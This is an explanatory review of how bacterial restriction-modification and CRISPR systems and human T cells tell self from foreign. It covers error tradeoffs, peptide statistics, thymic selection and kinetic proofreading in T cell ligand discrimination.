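Pleška, Qian and colleagues (2016), in *Bacterial autoimmunity due to a restriction-modification system*, made the first direct measurements of self-restriction. They compared *E. coli* carrying EcoRI with *E. coli* carrying EcoRV, which recognises GATATC. The cells also carried a gene that produced a fluorescent protein when they detected damage to their DNA.

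The figures are in Pleška's thesis, which reprints the paper. After correction for background glow, 0.91% of the cells with EcoRI showed damage, compared with 0.57% of cells with no such system. When the researchers watched individual cells under a microscope, those with EcoRI began a damage response 4.7 times per 1,000 minutes, and those whose restriction enzyme was disabled did so 2.8 times. EcoRV had no significant effect.

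Nearly all these false positives were harmless, because the glowing cells repaired their DNA and went on dividing normally. EcoRI did not measurably change the doubling time of ordinary cells, which was about 41 minutes. In mutants unable to repair broken DNA, it lengthened the doubling time from about 46 minutes to 49. EcoRI also put cells at a slight disadvantage in competition when nutrients were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. Repair reduces the harm from a false positive but does not change how often one occurs. Ruess and colleagues treat every cut as fatal in their model, so it probably overstates the harm to a healthy cell from cutting its own DNA.

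The difference between EcoRI and EcoRV comes from how likely each system is to cut a site before marking it. The number of targets doesn't explain it, since the *E. coli* genome has 1,888 EcoRV sites and only 599 EcoRI sites. Pleška and colleagues estimated this likelihood from how well each system stopped phage λ, and found that EcoRI was more effective per site. They concluded that a system that protects better against phages also attacks its own cell more.

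Comparing these two systems can't show that reducing one error must increase the other. EcoRI and EcoRV are different enzymes, made in different amounts, and the model allows a third system to have lower rates of both errors than either of them if the cell makes more of its enzymes. Researchers tested this more directly by changing the balance within the EcoRI system. When they forced cells to make extra restriction enzyme, the whole population glowed more brightly, and extra modification enzyme largely reversed this. This confirms that the balance between the enzymes controls self-restriction, but the researchers didn't measure how many phages escaped at each enzyme level.

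Bacterial genomes give indirect evidence that self-restriction has mattered over a longer time. GAATTC is only half as common in the *E. coli* genome as expected, whereas the EcoRV sequence is slightly more common than expected. Fewer sites mean fewer chances of a false positive, so natural selection may have removed them from the bacterium because they led to self-cutting, whereas it removed them from phages because they let the bacterium cut phage DNA. Across bacteria, sites are also rarer, on average, when the two enzymes are separate molecules than when they are fused into one. Separate enzymes can become unbalanced when a cell makes too much of one by chance or divides them unevenly between its daughters, and fusion prevents this.

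### CRISPR and the cost of tolerating mismatches

Restriction enzymes can't adapt to a phage that has escaped them. About 40% of bacteria and 85% of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, also have CRISPR-Cas, an immune system that stores pieces of phage DNA. When a phage infects the cell, Cas proteins can insert a piece of its DNA, usually 30 to 40 letters long, into the cell's genome as a "spacer". The cell copies each spacer into RNA, which guides other Cas proteins to cut matching DNA.

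CRISPR has the opposite problem to restriction-modification. A 30-letter sequence is specific enough to identify a phage, but the phage can change it. A single mutation can be enough to escape CRISPR types I and II, according to *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* (Chabas, Müller and colleagues, 2022). Type III is much harder to escape this way. Cas proteins that accept an imperfect match catch more of the mutants, but they are also more likely to cut a stretch of the cell's own genome that resembles the phage.

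Chen, Mayer and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Heterologous autoimmunity and prokaryotic immune defense*, estimated how likely such an accidental match is. Their calculation has four steps:

1. DNA has four letters. If both sequences are random, a given position matches by chance with probability 1/4, and l positions in a row all match with probability 4^−l.
2. A genome of L letters has about L places where a match could begin. The chance of an exact match somewhere is therefore about L × 4^−l, as long as this is small.
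3. A typical *E. coli* system has spacers of 32 letters. It also requires a particular motif of three letters beside the target, so l is 35. The genome has about 5 million letters. This gives about 4 × 10^−15, which is negligible.
4. Each tolerated mismatch adds to the number of sequences that count as a match, and the probability grows in proportion. If the system ignores 5 fixed positions, that number rises by 4^5, or about 1,000. If it also accepts mismatches at any 5 of the other 30 positions, the number rises by a further 35 million or so. The probability becomes about 1.5 × 10^−4.

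The required motif also solves a problem specific to CRISPR, which is that each spacer stored in the cell's genome perfectly matches the guide RNA copied from it. The DNA on either side of the spacers lacks the motif, so the Cas proteins don't cut them.

At 1 in 7,000 per spacer, a cell with 100 spacers would have about a 1.5% risk that at least one of them matched its own genome. But the risk depends heavily on the number of mismatches allowed. With the five fixed positions alone, it would be only about 4 in a trillion per spacer. In experiments, systems of this kind have tolerated up to ten mismatches, and a match that poor can prompt the cell to collect new spacers from the surrounding DNA without cutting immediately, though collecting spacers from its own genome would still be dangerous for the cell.

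A longer spacer can relax the tradeoff because each extra letter adds independent evidence, which lets the system recognise more heavily mutated phages at a similar risk to the cell. If a system tolerated mismatches anywhere, a spacer and motif totalling 35 letters with five mismatches allowed would match the cell's genome by accident about 4 times in 10 million. With 45 letters, the system could allow ten mismatches at a risk of about 8 in 10 million.

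### A test across 2,577 species

Chen and colleagues used this to predict how many spacers a species should have. If selection keeps the total risk of self-targeting below a fixed limit, and more spacers give better protection, the number of spacers N should grow until N times the risk per spacer reaches that limit. Since longer spacers are less risky, species with longer spacers should have more of them.

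If mismatches were never tolerated, each extra letter would allow four times as many spacers, and the natural logarithm of N would rise by ln 4, or 1.39, per letter. Mismatches make the slope slightly shallower, because a longer spacer has more positions where they can occur. With about five fixed and five variable mismatches and a typical length of 35, the predicted slope is 1.39 − 5/30, or about 1.2. Each extra letter should correspond to about 3.3 times as many spacers.

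They tested this on a public database of bacterial and archaeal genomes, using one strain from each species and dropping species that shared spacers with others. This left 2,577 species, with 1 to 812 spacers per genome. The fitted slope was 1.0 ± 0.1, meaning that each extra letter of spacer length went with about 2.7 times as many spacers. Taking one strain per genus gave the same pattern. Spacer length and number were unrelated in another 344 species that had spacers but no *cas* genes, and so couldn't use their spacers to cut DNA, including their own. Species with shorter spacers were also more likely to lack *cas* genes, as expected if shorter spacers made those genes more dangerous to keep.

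The agreement is impressive for a calculation that treats genomes as random letters. But a comparison across species can't show that avoiding self-targeting caused the pattern. A species' spacer length depends largely on its CRISPR subtype, and the subtypes differ in many other ways. Only 12 subtypes appeared in more than ten species each, so there may be far fewer independent cases than 2,577. Individual species also scatter widely around the line.

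Chen and colleagues give an alternative explanation. Short spacers that tolerate mismatches recognise more phages and are harder for a phage to escape, so a cell may need fewer of them. They reasonably argue that this wouldn't explain why species with short spacers more often lack *cas* genes. The 344 species are a weaker control than they seem, because cells without *cas* genes also can't acquire new spacers. Any relation between spacer length and number, whatever its cause, might therefore fade as these cells lose old spacers.

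Evidence on how much self-targeting harms bacteria is mixed. *CRISPR-Cas systems target endogenous genes to impact bacterial physiology* (2022) cites a finding that about 20% of bacteria with CRISPR have at least one spacer matching their own genome, and notes that this seldom does them serious harm. One possible reason is that many carry proteins, originally from phages, that block Cas proteins. If self-targeting is often harmless, it limits the number of spacers less than the theory requires.

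*Diversified local CRISPR-Cas immunity to viruses of Sulfolobus islandicus* (2019) reports a pattern closer to the theory's assumptions in an archaeon that lives in hot springs. Of 50 strains from one site, three had spacers matching a virus inserted in their own genome. These three ranked second, fourth and sixth for number of spacers. More spacers seem to bring more accidental self-targeting, but three strains are very few, and strains that tolerate self-targeting may be better able to keep many spacers.

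Autoimmunity also matters in models of how often a cell should collect spacers. In the model of Chabas and colleagues, collecting more spacers was always better for the bacteria unless self-targeting occurred, in which case an intermediate rate was best. That rate was about 100 times higher than experiments have measured, so either self-targeting does more harm than they assumed or something else keeps the rate down. Bradde, Mora and Walczak (2019), in *Cost and benefits of clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats spacer acquisition*, found that the best rate also depends on how many bacteria and phages are present at the start.

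*RecA-dependent or independent recombination of plasmid DNA generates a conflict* (2024) notes that bacteria often switch on defence genes only when cells are crowded, which is when phages spread most easily. They therefore risk attacking themselves mainly when the base rate of threats is high.

Chen and colleagues propose two more direct tests of their explanation. One is to search genomes for spacers that nearly match the cell's own DNA and check whether cells with such spacers more often have damaged *cas* genes or proteins that block them. The other is to measure in the laboratory whether CRISPR systems with short spacers collect new ones more slowly than systems with long spacers, which would be expected if each short spacer carries a greater risk.

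## How different foreign peptides are from the body's own

Human cells don't mark their own proteins the way a bacterium can mark its own DNA, so cytotoxic T cells, which kill infected cells, have to recognise a virus largely from the sequences of its proteins. Those sequences follow almost the same statistical pattern as the body's own, yet T cells usually attack infected cells and leave healthy ones alone.

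A cell cuts some of its proteins into short chains of amino acids, called peptides, and displays them on its surface, where MHC (major histocompatibility complex) molecules hold them. The peptides that cytotoxic T cells inspect are typically 8 to 11 amino acids long, most often nine. A cell infected with a virus displays some of the virus's peptides alongside its own.

Each T cell carries many copies of one receptor and responds when that receptor binds strongly enough to a displayed peptide. In *The influence of T cell development on pathogen specificity and autoreactivity*, Košmrlj, Kardar and Chakraborty (2011) explain that each receptor recognises several peptides, but that changing a single amino acid in one of them usually prevents recognition.

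Developing T cells assemble their receptor genes partly at random, so some receptors bind strongly to self peptides. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* points out that the ability to tell self from nonself therefore can't be entirely inherited. Each individual acquires part of it in the thymus, an organ in the chest where developing T cells meet a sample of self peptides. A T cell usually dies if it binds any of them too strongly (negative selection), and it must bind at least one moderately well to survive (positive selection).

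Negative selection reduces false positives, but if viral peptides resemble self peptides, it also removes T cells that would have recognised a virus, which increases false negatives.

### The best a general rule could do

Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *How different are self and nonself?*, measured the resemblance. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so about 512 billion sequences of nine are possible. Human proteins contain only about 10 million of them, too few to estimate the probability of each sequence by counting. The researchers instead built a maximum entropy model, which is the most random distribution that still matches chosen features of the data. They matched four features:

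1. the average number of each amino acid in a peptide;
2. how the numbers of any two amino acids vary together;
3. how the numbers of any three vary together;
4. how the association between two amino acids depends on the distance between them.

The model also predicted features it had not been fitted to, such as correlations among the amino acids at three positions, and these predictions largely agreed with real human peptides. The distribution is so uneven that two peptides drawn from it are thousands of times more likely to be identical than two random strings of amino acids.

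They then fitted the same kind of model to the proteins of viruses that infect humans. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the viral and human distributions was only about 0.2 bits, so a typical viral peptide is about 15% more probable under the viral model than under the human one. The malaria parasite, whose genome has an unusual composition, differed most from humans of the pathogens they compared.

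Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the total variation distance to the square root of half this divergence, measured in natural logarithms. The divergence here is 0.14 in those units, so the distance is at most 0.26, and any rule's false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to at least 74%. A rule that caught 90% of viral peptides would flag at least 64% of self peptides. The ROC curve that Mayer and colleagues calculated also shows that a high detection rate requires a nearly equal false-positive rate.

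The rule, which flags the peptides that look least human, is imprecise even at a very strict threshold. Suppose there are ten self peptides for every foreign one, and the threshold is so strict that the rule catches only one foreign peptide in a thousand. Its precision would still be only about 50%. Among 10,000 self peptides and 1,000 foreign ones, it would raise one correct alarm and one false alarm, and miss the other 999 foreign peptides.

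Pooling many peptides would quickly reduce both false positives and false negatives if they all came from one source and gave independent readings. But an infected cell displays viral peptides mixed with its own, and nothing indicates which ones came from the same source.

### Why a memorised list works

A general rule treats human peptides as samples from a distribution and tests whether a new peptide looks typical of it. But the body's peptides are also a fixed list, and most possible sequences are not on it. A detector that stored the whole list and flagged everything else would make no false positives and would miss only the viral peptides that also occur in humans. Mayer and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the peptides in human viruses do, so the two error rates would add up to about 0.1%, instead of at least 74% for a general rule.

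Both detectors examine the same peptide, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to both, but the second also has a complete list of the sequences the body contains. For any sequence missing from that list, the likelihood ratio of foreign to self is infinite, however human the sequence looks.

Memorising examples usually makes a poor detector. A program that had memorised a thousand photographs of dogs would fail to recognise a new dog, which engineers call overfitting. T cells avoid this problem because most of the self peptides they meet later are among those already memorised.

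The gaps between entries on the list are small, however. For any sequence of nine amino acids, 171 others differ from it in one position, about 13,000 in two and about 576,000 in three. If human peptides were scattered at random, about one sequence in 50,000 would be human, so the human peptide nearest to any given sequence would usually be three substitutions away. Real peptides cluster much more tightly. More than 1% of viral peptides are a single substitution away from a human one, and exact matches are about 50 times as common as they would be by chance.

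A virus with 10,000 amino acids in its proteins would therefore share about ten peptides with its host. No detector that reads only the sequence could flag those ten without attacking the body's own cells. T cells can still detect the virus by responding to its other peptides.

The model of Mayer and colleagues predicts nearly all of the overlap without assuming that viruses evolved to imitate us. The overlap may arise because viral and human proteins have to fold and work in the same cells. Exact matches were slightly more common than the model predicted, which may reflect imitation in particular cases.

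### The best targets lie close to self

T cells that target sequences very unlike human ones would rarely cause autoimmunity, but they would also rarely detect a virus, because viral peptides are most common among sequences similar to human ones. Mayer and colleagues therefore predicted that T cells should focus on peptides as similar as possible to the body's own without being identical. Their 2022 preprint predicted the greatest sensitivity to peptides one amino acid substitution away from the body's own. The journal version, *How Different are Self and Nonself?* (Tiffeau-Mayer, Levine and colleagues, 2026), changes this to one or two substitutions.

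In cancer, for example, a mutation can create a peptide that differs from a normal one by a single amino acid, and T cells sometimes respond to it strongly. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (Bourassa, Achar and colleagues, 2025) describes one such peptide that bound its receptor 20 times better than the normal version and was 200 times more potent at activating T cells.

Mayer and colleagues also tested the prediction on a public database of experiments that exposed human T cells to foreign peptides. Peptides one or two substitutions from self provoked a response more often than peptides three or more away, and exact matches provoked fewer responses, as expected after negative selection. The team excluded experiments on cancer, allergy and autoimmune disease, which would have favoured peptides close to self. They also kept only the most common type of experiment, because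 reported response rates differed greatly between types. Some bias probably remains, because researchers don't choose the peptides they test at random.

Positive selection might also explain the pattern. T cells survive only if they bind some self peptide, so few may be able to recognise a peptide very unlike self. Koncz, Balogh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-mediated positive selection of T cells sets an obstacle to the recognition*, argue that this leaves people unable to respond to many foreign peptides. The two explanations are compatible, since positive selection could be how the body directs T cells towards the region where most viral peptides lie. But the database alone can't show that the pattern exists because it improves detection.

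### Whether T cells can learn the list

Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, conclude that T cells can't learn self through rules and would have to scan it exhaustively, or learn it "by heart". They also argue that if a rule for recognising self existed, pathogens would evolve peptides that satisfied it.

Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) support the first point with simulations in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* They began with text instead of peptides. They generated every possible six-letter receptor, deleted those that reacted to any of 500 short strings from an English book, and tested the survivors on new strings. The survivors reacted more to Xhosa, a South African language, than to unseen English, so the effect of deletion had generalized to English beyond the 500 strings, but they couldn't distinguish one English book from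 another.

Wortel and colleagues repeated this with peptides from humans and eight pathogens, and found the human and pathogen peptides harder to tell apart than modern and medieval English. Most HIV peptides resembled human peptides more than they resembled other HIV peptides. Deleting receptors that reacted to a random sample of self peptides left the remaining receptors with only a slight preference for HIV. A sample chosen to avoid near-duplicates worked much better, but nobody has shown that the thymus displays such a sample.

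A developing T cell does not have time to screen every self peptide. Mora and Walczak cite an estimate that it screens about 7,000, or 2% to 10% of those the body displays. Healthy people carry many self-reactive T cells, as one would expect from incomplete screening.

Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, offer a way around the shortage. They model the roughly 426,000 self peptides that one common type of MHC molecule can display, and estimate that each T cell meets between 20,000 and 200,000 of them. A T cell doesn't need to meet every self peptide it could attack, because meeting any one of them is enough to delete it.

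Because self peptides are clustered, a receptor aimed at one of them typically reacts to 24 others. If a T cell meets a random tenth of all self peptides, the chance that it misses all 24 is about 8%. If self peptides were scattered at random, its receptor would typically react to only eight others, and the chance of missing them all would be 43%. In the full model, which also allows for some peptides being far more abundant than others, meeting 10% of self peptides prevents about 90% of T cells' reactivity to self.

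This works only because the thymus displays nearly all the self peptides found elsewhere in the body; just 0.6% were missing. In a rare disease, mutations in the gene *AIRE* stop thymus cells from producing many proteins that other organs make, and the patients' immune systems attack several organs. When Meyer and colleagues removed the affected genes from their model, the surviving T cells disproportionately targeted the organs that the disease damages.

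The 90% figure concerns false positives. A T cell repertoire can tolerate self by responding weakly to everything, so the number of remaining T cells that recognise viruses also matters. Negative selection in the model cut the typical number of receptors that recognise a self peptide from 1,632 to 107, but hardly changed the number that recognise a random peptide. Random peptides differ more from self than real viral peptides do, so this comparison probably understates the loss of T cells that recognise viruses. Wortel and colleagues used real HIV peptides and found that T cells that recognise HIV were deleted almost as often as self-reactive ones.

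Screening T cells against every self peptide would remove most of the repertoire, since about 82% of the possible receptors in the model of Meyer and colleagues react to at least one. It would also leave the same gaps every time, which pathogens could evolve to exploit. Incomplete screening leaves more self-reactive T cells. Other mechanisms must restrain them, including regulatory T cells and possibly a requirement that many T cells respond together.

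### What the sequence leaves out

Some immunologists doubt that self and nonself are the right classes. Bourassa and colleagues call the division too binary and possibly tautological, since immunologists may be defining nonself as whatever triggers an immune response. Duhamel and Salzet (2025), in *Self or nonself*, list cases that it handles badly. A mother's immune system normally tolerates a fetus that carries the father's genes, and the body tolerates many of the microbes that live in it. Tumours are dangerous but consist almost entirely of self. A detector with a perfect list of self peptides would therefore still make errors if the aim is to detect harm. Duhamel and Salzet still consider the division useful for understanding transplant rejection and the prevention of autoimmunity.

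The state of the surrounding tissue provides evidence that a peptide's sequence lacks. The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in the 1990s that immune responses depend on signals of danger, such as molecules released by damaged cells. On this view, the body may tolerate a peptide in healthy tissue and attack it in injured tissue. Danger signals could help distinguish a harmful microbe from a harmless one with similar peptides. But injury without infection also releases these signals, and the resulting immune response may target the body's own tissue.

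The speed of change is another possible source of evidence. *Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (Mauffette Denis, Mochulska and colleagues, 2025) suggests that something besides sequence matters, because the distributions of foreign peptides and the body's own are nearly identical. In its model, a fast-growing infection provokes a response that eliminates it, while a slow-growing one persists alongside a weak response. The starting size of the infection makes little difference unless it is large. Such a detector could tolerate stable foreign material, such as resident microbes, but it could also miss a slow-growing tumour.

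Finally, a T cell's receptor mainly contacts the six amino acids in positions 3 to 8 of a peptide, so it cannot distinguish every pair of sequences, although the statistics of whole peptides assume it can. The 426,000 self peptides in the model of Meyer and colleagues cover about one in 150 of the possible sequences of six amino acids. The gaps between self peptides are therefore much smaller for a receptor than for a computer comparing all nine amino acids. How well a T cell can use these gaps to tell foreign peptides from self depends on physical differences in binding, such as how long the receptor stays bound to each peptide.

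## How well a T cell receptor tells ligands apart

A T cell receptor's ligand is a peptide together with the MHC molecule that holds it. A foreign ligand usually stays bound longer than one of the body's own, called a self ligand, so how long a ligand stays bound is evidence of which kind it is. The evidence is noisy because ligands detach at random times, so a foreign ligand sometimes leaves early and a self ligand sometimes stays longer than usual.

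The number of self ligands makes the problem harder. *Progressive enhancement of kinetic proofreading in T cell antigen discrimination* (Britain, Town and Weiner, 2022) cites findings that a T cell can detect one to ten foreign molecules on a cell that displays at least 100,000 times as many self molecules. A T cell could not do this by counting occupied receptors, because ten ligands that each stay bound for 1 second occupy as many receptors, on average, as one ligand that stays bound for 10 seconds.

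### Proofreading by delay

Cells have a similar problem when they copy DNA or build proteins, because a wrong building block binds almost as well as the right one. Yet they make only about one error in a billion when copying DNA and one in 10,000 when building proteins. In 1974 and 1975, the physicist John Hopfield and the biologist Jacques Ninio explained these low error rates with a mechanism called kinetic proofreading (Franco and Velázquez, 2024, *A stochastic version of the Hopfield-Ninio kinetic proofreading model*). Timothy McKeithan applied it to T cells in 1995.

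In his version, the receptor must complete a series of chemical steps after a ligand binds, and only then does it signal. If the ligand falls off first, the receptor resets and the next ligand starts from the beginning. At each step, the receptor moves on at a rate k_p and the ligand falls off at a rate k_off, which is one divided by its average binding time. This is the same kind of race as the one between a bacterium's two enzymes at each site on a phage's DNA. With N steps:

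probability that a binding event produces a signal = (k_p/(k_p + k_off))^N

The table compares a ligand that stays bound for 10 seconds on average with one that stays bound for 1 second. The second row uses the number of steps and the total delay estimated for human T cells in *The discriminatory power of the T cell receptor* (Pettmann, Huhn and colleagues, 2021).

| Mechanism | 10-second ligand signals | 1-second ligand signals | Ratio |
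|---|---|---|---|
| One step that takes 2.8 seconds on average | 78% | 26% | 3 |
| 2.67 steps that take 2.8 seconds in total | 77% | 15% | 5 |
| 5.34 steps that take 5.6 seconds in total | 59% | 2.2% | 27 |
| A perfectly regular timer of 2.8 seconds | 76% | 6% | 12 |

Doubling the number of steps cuts the short-lived ligand's signals from 15% to 2.2%, but it also loses nearly a quarter of the long-lived ligand's signals. The threshold claim therefore applies at the scale of a single molecule, where a longer delay reduces false positives and increases false negatives.

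In the first two rows, several short steps work better than one slow step because their total duration varies less. A single random step varies so much in duration that a short-lived ligand often gets through by chance. As the number of steps grows, the delay approaches a fixed length, as in the last row.

No mechanism can do better than such a timer on a single binding event. The longer a ligand stays bound, the higher the likelihood ratio in favour of the long-lived kind, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best rule is to signal once binding has lasted a certain time. *Reliable ligand discrimination in stochastic multistep kinetic proofreading* (Li and Chou, 2024) gives the two error rates for this rule, which determine the tradeoff curve. If foreign ligands stay bound ten times as long as self ligands, a timer that responds to 1% of self ligands responds to 63% of foreign ones. If they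 stay only twice as long, it responds to 10% of foreign ones.

### How sharp the discrimination is

Immunologists long believed that T cells told ligands apart far better than the second row of the table indicates. In early studies of three mouse receptors, peptides that seemed to bind three to five times more weakly than the usual target produced no response, even at 100,000 times the concentration.

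Pettmann and colleagues doubted the binding measurements. The standard technique, surface plasmon resonance, fixes ligands to a surface, passes receptors over them and measures how many bind. This gives the dissociation constant, K_D, the receptor concentration at which half of the ligands are occupied. A higher K_D means weaker binding.

To find the half-way point, researchers need to know the maximum. Receptors clump together at high concentrations, which limits how much researchers can use, and with a weak ligand the signal is still rising at that limit. Researchers usually estimated the maximum and the K_D together from this incomplete curve, but many pairs of values fit such a curve equally well. Pettmann and colleagues found that this made some weak ligands look 100 times stronger than they were.

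They measured the maximum separately, so that they had only the K_D left to estimate. At the end of each experiment, they added an antibody that binds only to correctly folded MHC molecules, which showed how many usable ligands the surface held. They calibrated the antibody with strong ligands, whose maximum is easy to see.

They then gave human T cells a receptor for a tumour peptide and tested them against variants of that peptide. For each variant they recorded the concentration that activated 15% of the cells. The response weakened gradually, with no sharp cutoff. T cells responded even to a peptide with a K_D of about 1,300 micromolar, compared with 7 micromolar for the receptor's normal target.

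Pettmann and colleagues summarised this in one number, the discrimination power α:

concentration needed for a response ∝ (K_D)^α

If the response depended only on the number of occupied receptors, α would be 1, and a ligand that bound five times more weakly would need five times the concentration. The measured values were between 1.8 and 2.1, and at α = 2 the weaker ligand needs 25 times the concentration. The early mouse studies implied an α of about 9, which would require 2 million times the concentration.

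Combining the old mouse experiments with newer binding measurements lowered the average α from 9 to 2.2. The most striking case was a mouse receptor called OT-I and a peptide called E1. In the original data, E1 bound only 3.5 times more weakly than the normal target but was 5 million times less effective at making T cells kill. A later study couldn't detect any E1 binding, so E1 may have been ineffective because it didn't bind. Across many published mouse and human T cell receptors, excluding the original mouse data, α averaged 2.0. They discriminate better than receptors for hormones, growth factors and immune signalling proteins, which had values of 1 or below.

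Some doubt remained about OT-I, the receptor behind much of the belief in near-perfect discrimination. Huhn, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025), in *Murine T-cell receptor OT-I exhibits imperfect discrimination between foreign and self-antigens*, measured how strongly OT-I binds 19 peptides at body temperature. They also corrected for misfolded ligands, which made up 20% to 50% of the ligands on the test surfaces, depending on the peptide. The receptor bound weakly to these too, which made the weakest ligands appear to bind up to four times more strongly than they did.

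E1 binds about 100 times more weakly than the normal target, not three times. With a difference that large, a discrimination power of only 2.5 is enough to produce a 100,000-fold difference in the concentration required. Two self peptides that help OT-I cells through positive selection bound 59 and 115 times more weakly than the foreign peptide. Huhn and colleagues conclude that OT-I discriminates about as well as other T cell receptors.

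These data also weaken an alternative explanation, that mechanical forces between the two cells sharpen discrimination. The evidence for that explanation was that small differences in binding in solution corresponded to much larger differences at the cell surface. With the corrected values, the two measurements nearly agree.

### What a discrimination power of 2 means

A T cell with α = 2 responds equally to a foreign ligand and to 10,000 times as much of a self ligand that binds 100 times more weakly. Pettmann and colleagues note that receptors involved in autoimmunity typically bind their self targets 10 to 100 times more weakly than foreign ones. A tissue that makes 100 to 10,000 times more of such a target than usual could therefore provoke an attack, even if the T cells have no defect.

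Discrimination power is separate from sensitivity, which here means how little ligand a T cell needs to respond, not the share of threats it detects. The two meanings of sensitivity are related, since infected cells often display few foreign ligands. In the human experiments, the amount of ligand needed varied about 1,000-fold between receptors and cell types, while α stayed close to 2.

The co-receptors CD4 and CD8 appear to make T cells more sensitive to ligand but less able to tell ligands apart. They sit on the T cell's surface and bind the MHC molecule, as the T cell receptor does, and they let T cells respond to smaller amounts of ligand. Pettmann and colleagues found higher discrimination in studies that had disabled this binding.

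Two other molecules, CD2 and LFA-1, which help the T cell adhere to the cell it is inspecting, improved both discrimination and sensitivity. With ligands alone on a plastic plate, α was only 1.1. Adding a binding partner for either molecule raised α above 1.5 and made the T cells respond to about 100 times less ligand. CD2 and LFA-1 therefore seem to move a T cell to a higher curve, whereas the co-receptors move it along the same curve.

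Proofreading fits these results. When Pettmann and colleagues fitted McKeithan's model to 17 experiments with living target cells, the best estimates were 2.67 steps and a delay of 2.8 seconds. They suggest that the number of steps is fractional because one of three steps sometimes persists after the ligand leaves, so the next ligand has fewer steps to complete. The number of steps sets how steeply the response falls among the weakest ligands. Strong ligands nearly always stay bound longer than the delay, so the response varies less among them and the average steepness over the whole range is lower. Huhn and colleagues also found that OT-I discriminates best among weak ligands.

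### What a full record of binding times could reveal

A ligand can bind receptors many times while two cells are in contact, which gives the T cell more evidence. Li and Chou calculated the error probabilities for a T cell that responds as soon as one binding event outlasts a timer. Each additional binding event lowers the chance of missing a foreign ligand but raises the chance of a false alarm.

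Suppose foreign ligands stay bound twice as long as self ligands on average, and a cell displays only one kind. With one binding event, the best timer setting misses 50% of the foreign ligands and responds to 25% of the self ligands. With 700 binding events and the timer set to five times the foreign ligand's average binding time, the T cell misses 0.9% and falsely responds to 3.1%. With 150,000 binding events and the timer set to ten times the average, the rates fall to 0.1% and 0.03%. Both errors can therefore become very small, but the number of binding events has to grow exponentially with the timer setting.

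This rule discards most of the evidence, because it ignores every binding event that ends before the timer does. A T cell that optimally combined the lengths of all events would need at most 55 of them, instead of 700, to get the two error rates down to the same 4% total.

The task is harder when foreign and self ligands are mixed on the same cell. Mora (2015), in *Physical limit to concentration sensing amid spurious ligands*, derived the limit for this case. The detector in his calculation records when every receptor binds and releases a ligand, and compares the likelihood of that record with and without a small share of foreign ligands. He showed that both error rates fall exponentially with the number of binding events. For example, if 4.5% of the ligands are foreign and they stay bound 1.4 times as long as the others, 100,000 binding events bring both error rates down to about 0.04%.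 If only 1% are foreign, reaching the same accuracy takes about 2 million events.

The number of binding events needed to detect foreign ligands depends on whether they stay bound more than twice as long as self ligands. Below that ratio, each event gives little evidence. Foreign ligands produce only a slight excess of long events, and the number of events needed grows with the square of their rarity. Above it, some events last so long that a self ligand would almost never produce them. A few of these can be enough to detect foreign ligands, so the number of events needed grows more slowly. If one ligand in 10,000 is foreign, the number needed, leaving aside constant factors, is 100 million below the twofold ratio, 1 million when foreign ligands stay three times as long, and 100,000 when they stay five times as long. Mora notes that the same scaling applies to a detector that can stop as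 soon as the evidence is clear, as in Wald's sequential test.

Mora placed T cells in the easier regime, based on estimates that foreign ligands stay bound three to five times as long as self ligands. The revised measurements suggest even larger differences for some pairs, if binding times differ as much as K_D does.

He also designed a chain of receptor states that approaches the limit. It resembles proofreading, except that the receptor signals at every stage, and its first signal, on binding, counts against a foreign ligand. Short binding events therefore lower the total and long ones raise it. With many states, the chain can match the best rule when foreign ligands stay bound less than twice as long as self ligands. It does worse in the easier case where they stay longer, because the best rule then depends on rare, very long events that a chain of chemical reactions records poorly. The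 limit assumes that both binding times are known in advance, whereas a T cell meets many kinds of self ligand.

Cells can sometimes overcome such limits by sensing as a group. *Cell sensing* (Mugler and Rose, 2026) reviews experiments in which clusters of cells, including immune cells, followed chemical gradients too faint for a single cell to detect.

### Does proofreading help once chance is counted?

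McKeithan's model compares average signals, but the number of signalling molecules a receptor produces varies by chance, even with the same ligand. Kirby and Zilman (2023), in *Proofreading does not result in more reliable ligand discrimination in receptor signaling*, studied how well a cell could identify a ligand from that number. They concluded that proofreading typically makes identification less reliable, and that under most conditions biologists consider, each additional proofreading step reduces reliability further.

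Proofreading increases the ratio between the average signals from two ligands, but it also lowers both averages, and small numbers vary more relative to their average. If the long-lived ligand produces only two or three molecules on average, it will sometimes produce none.

Xiao and Galstyan (2024) replied in *With the leisure of time, kinetic proofreading can still perform reliable ligand discrimination* that this conclusion depends on giving the receptor the same amount of time however many steps it has. They instead increased the time with the number of steps, so that the long-lived ligand always produced the same average number of molecules. The table shows the averages calculated from the settings in their letter, in which one ligand stays bound twice as long as the other.

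| Proofreading steps | Molecules in a fixed time, long-lived and short-lived ligand | Time needed to keep the long-lived ligand at 40 | Molecules in that time, long-lived and short-lived ligand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 25 | 1 | 40 and 25 |
| 1 | 16 and 6.3 | 2.5 times as long | 40 and 16 |
| 2 | 6.4 and 1.6 | 6.3 times as long | 40 and 9.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 and 0.4 | 16 times as long | 40 and 6.1 |

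In a fixed time, the two numbers soon become so small that their distributions overlap heavily. With the extra time, the short-lived ligand's number falls towards zero while the other stays at 40. Xiao and Galstyan plotted the ROC curves and found that each step raised the curve with the extra time but lowered it with a fixed time.

In *Reply to Xiao and Galstyan*, Kirby (2024) did not dispute the calculation. He pointed out that each step multiplies the time required by the same factor, and that a T cell spends only a few minutes scanning another cell. He accepted that other kinds of cell may have more time.

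The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics, and the question is how much time a T cell can spare. In the table's example, each step multiplies the time by 2.5. If 10 seconds were enough without proofreading, three steps would take under three minutes, which a T cell could spare, but ten steps would take more than a day. This makes the two or three steps that Pettmann and colleagues inferred more plausible than the long chains that near-perfect discrimination would need. Pettmann and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of steps is small because a short delay lets each T cell scan many cells quickly.

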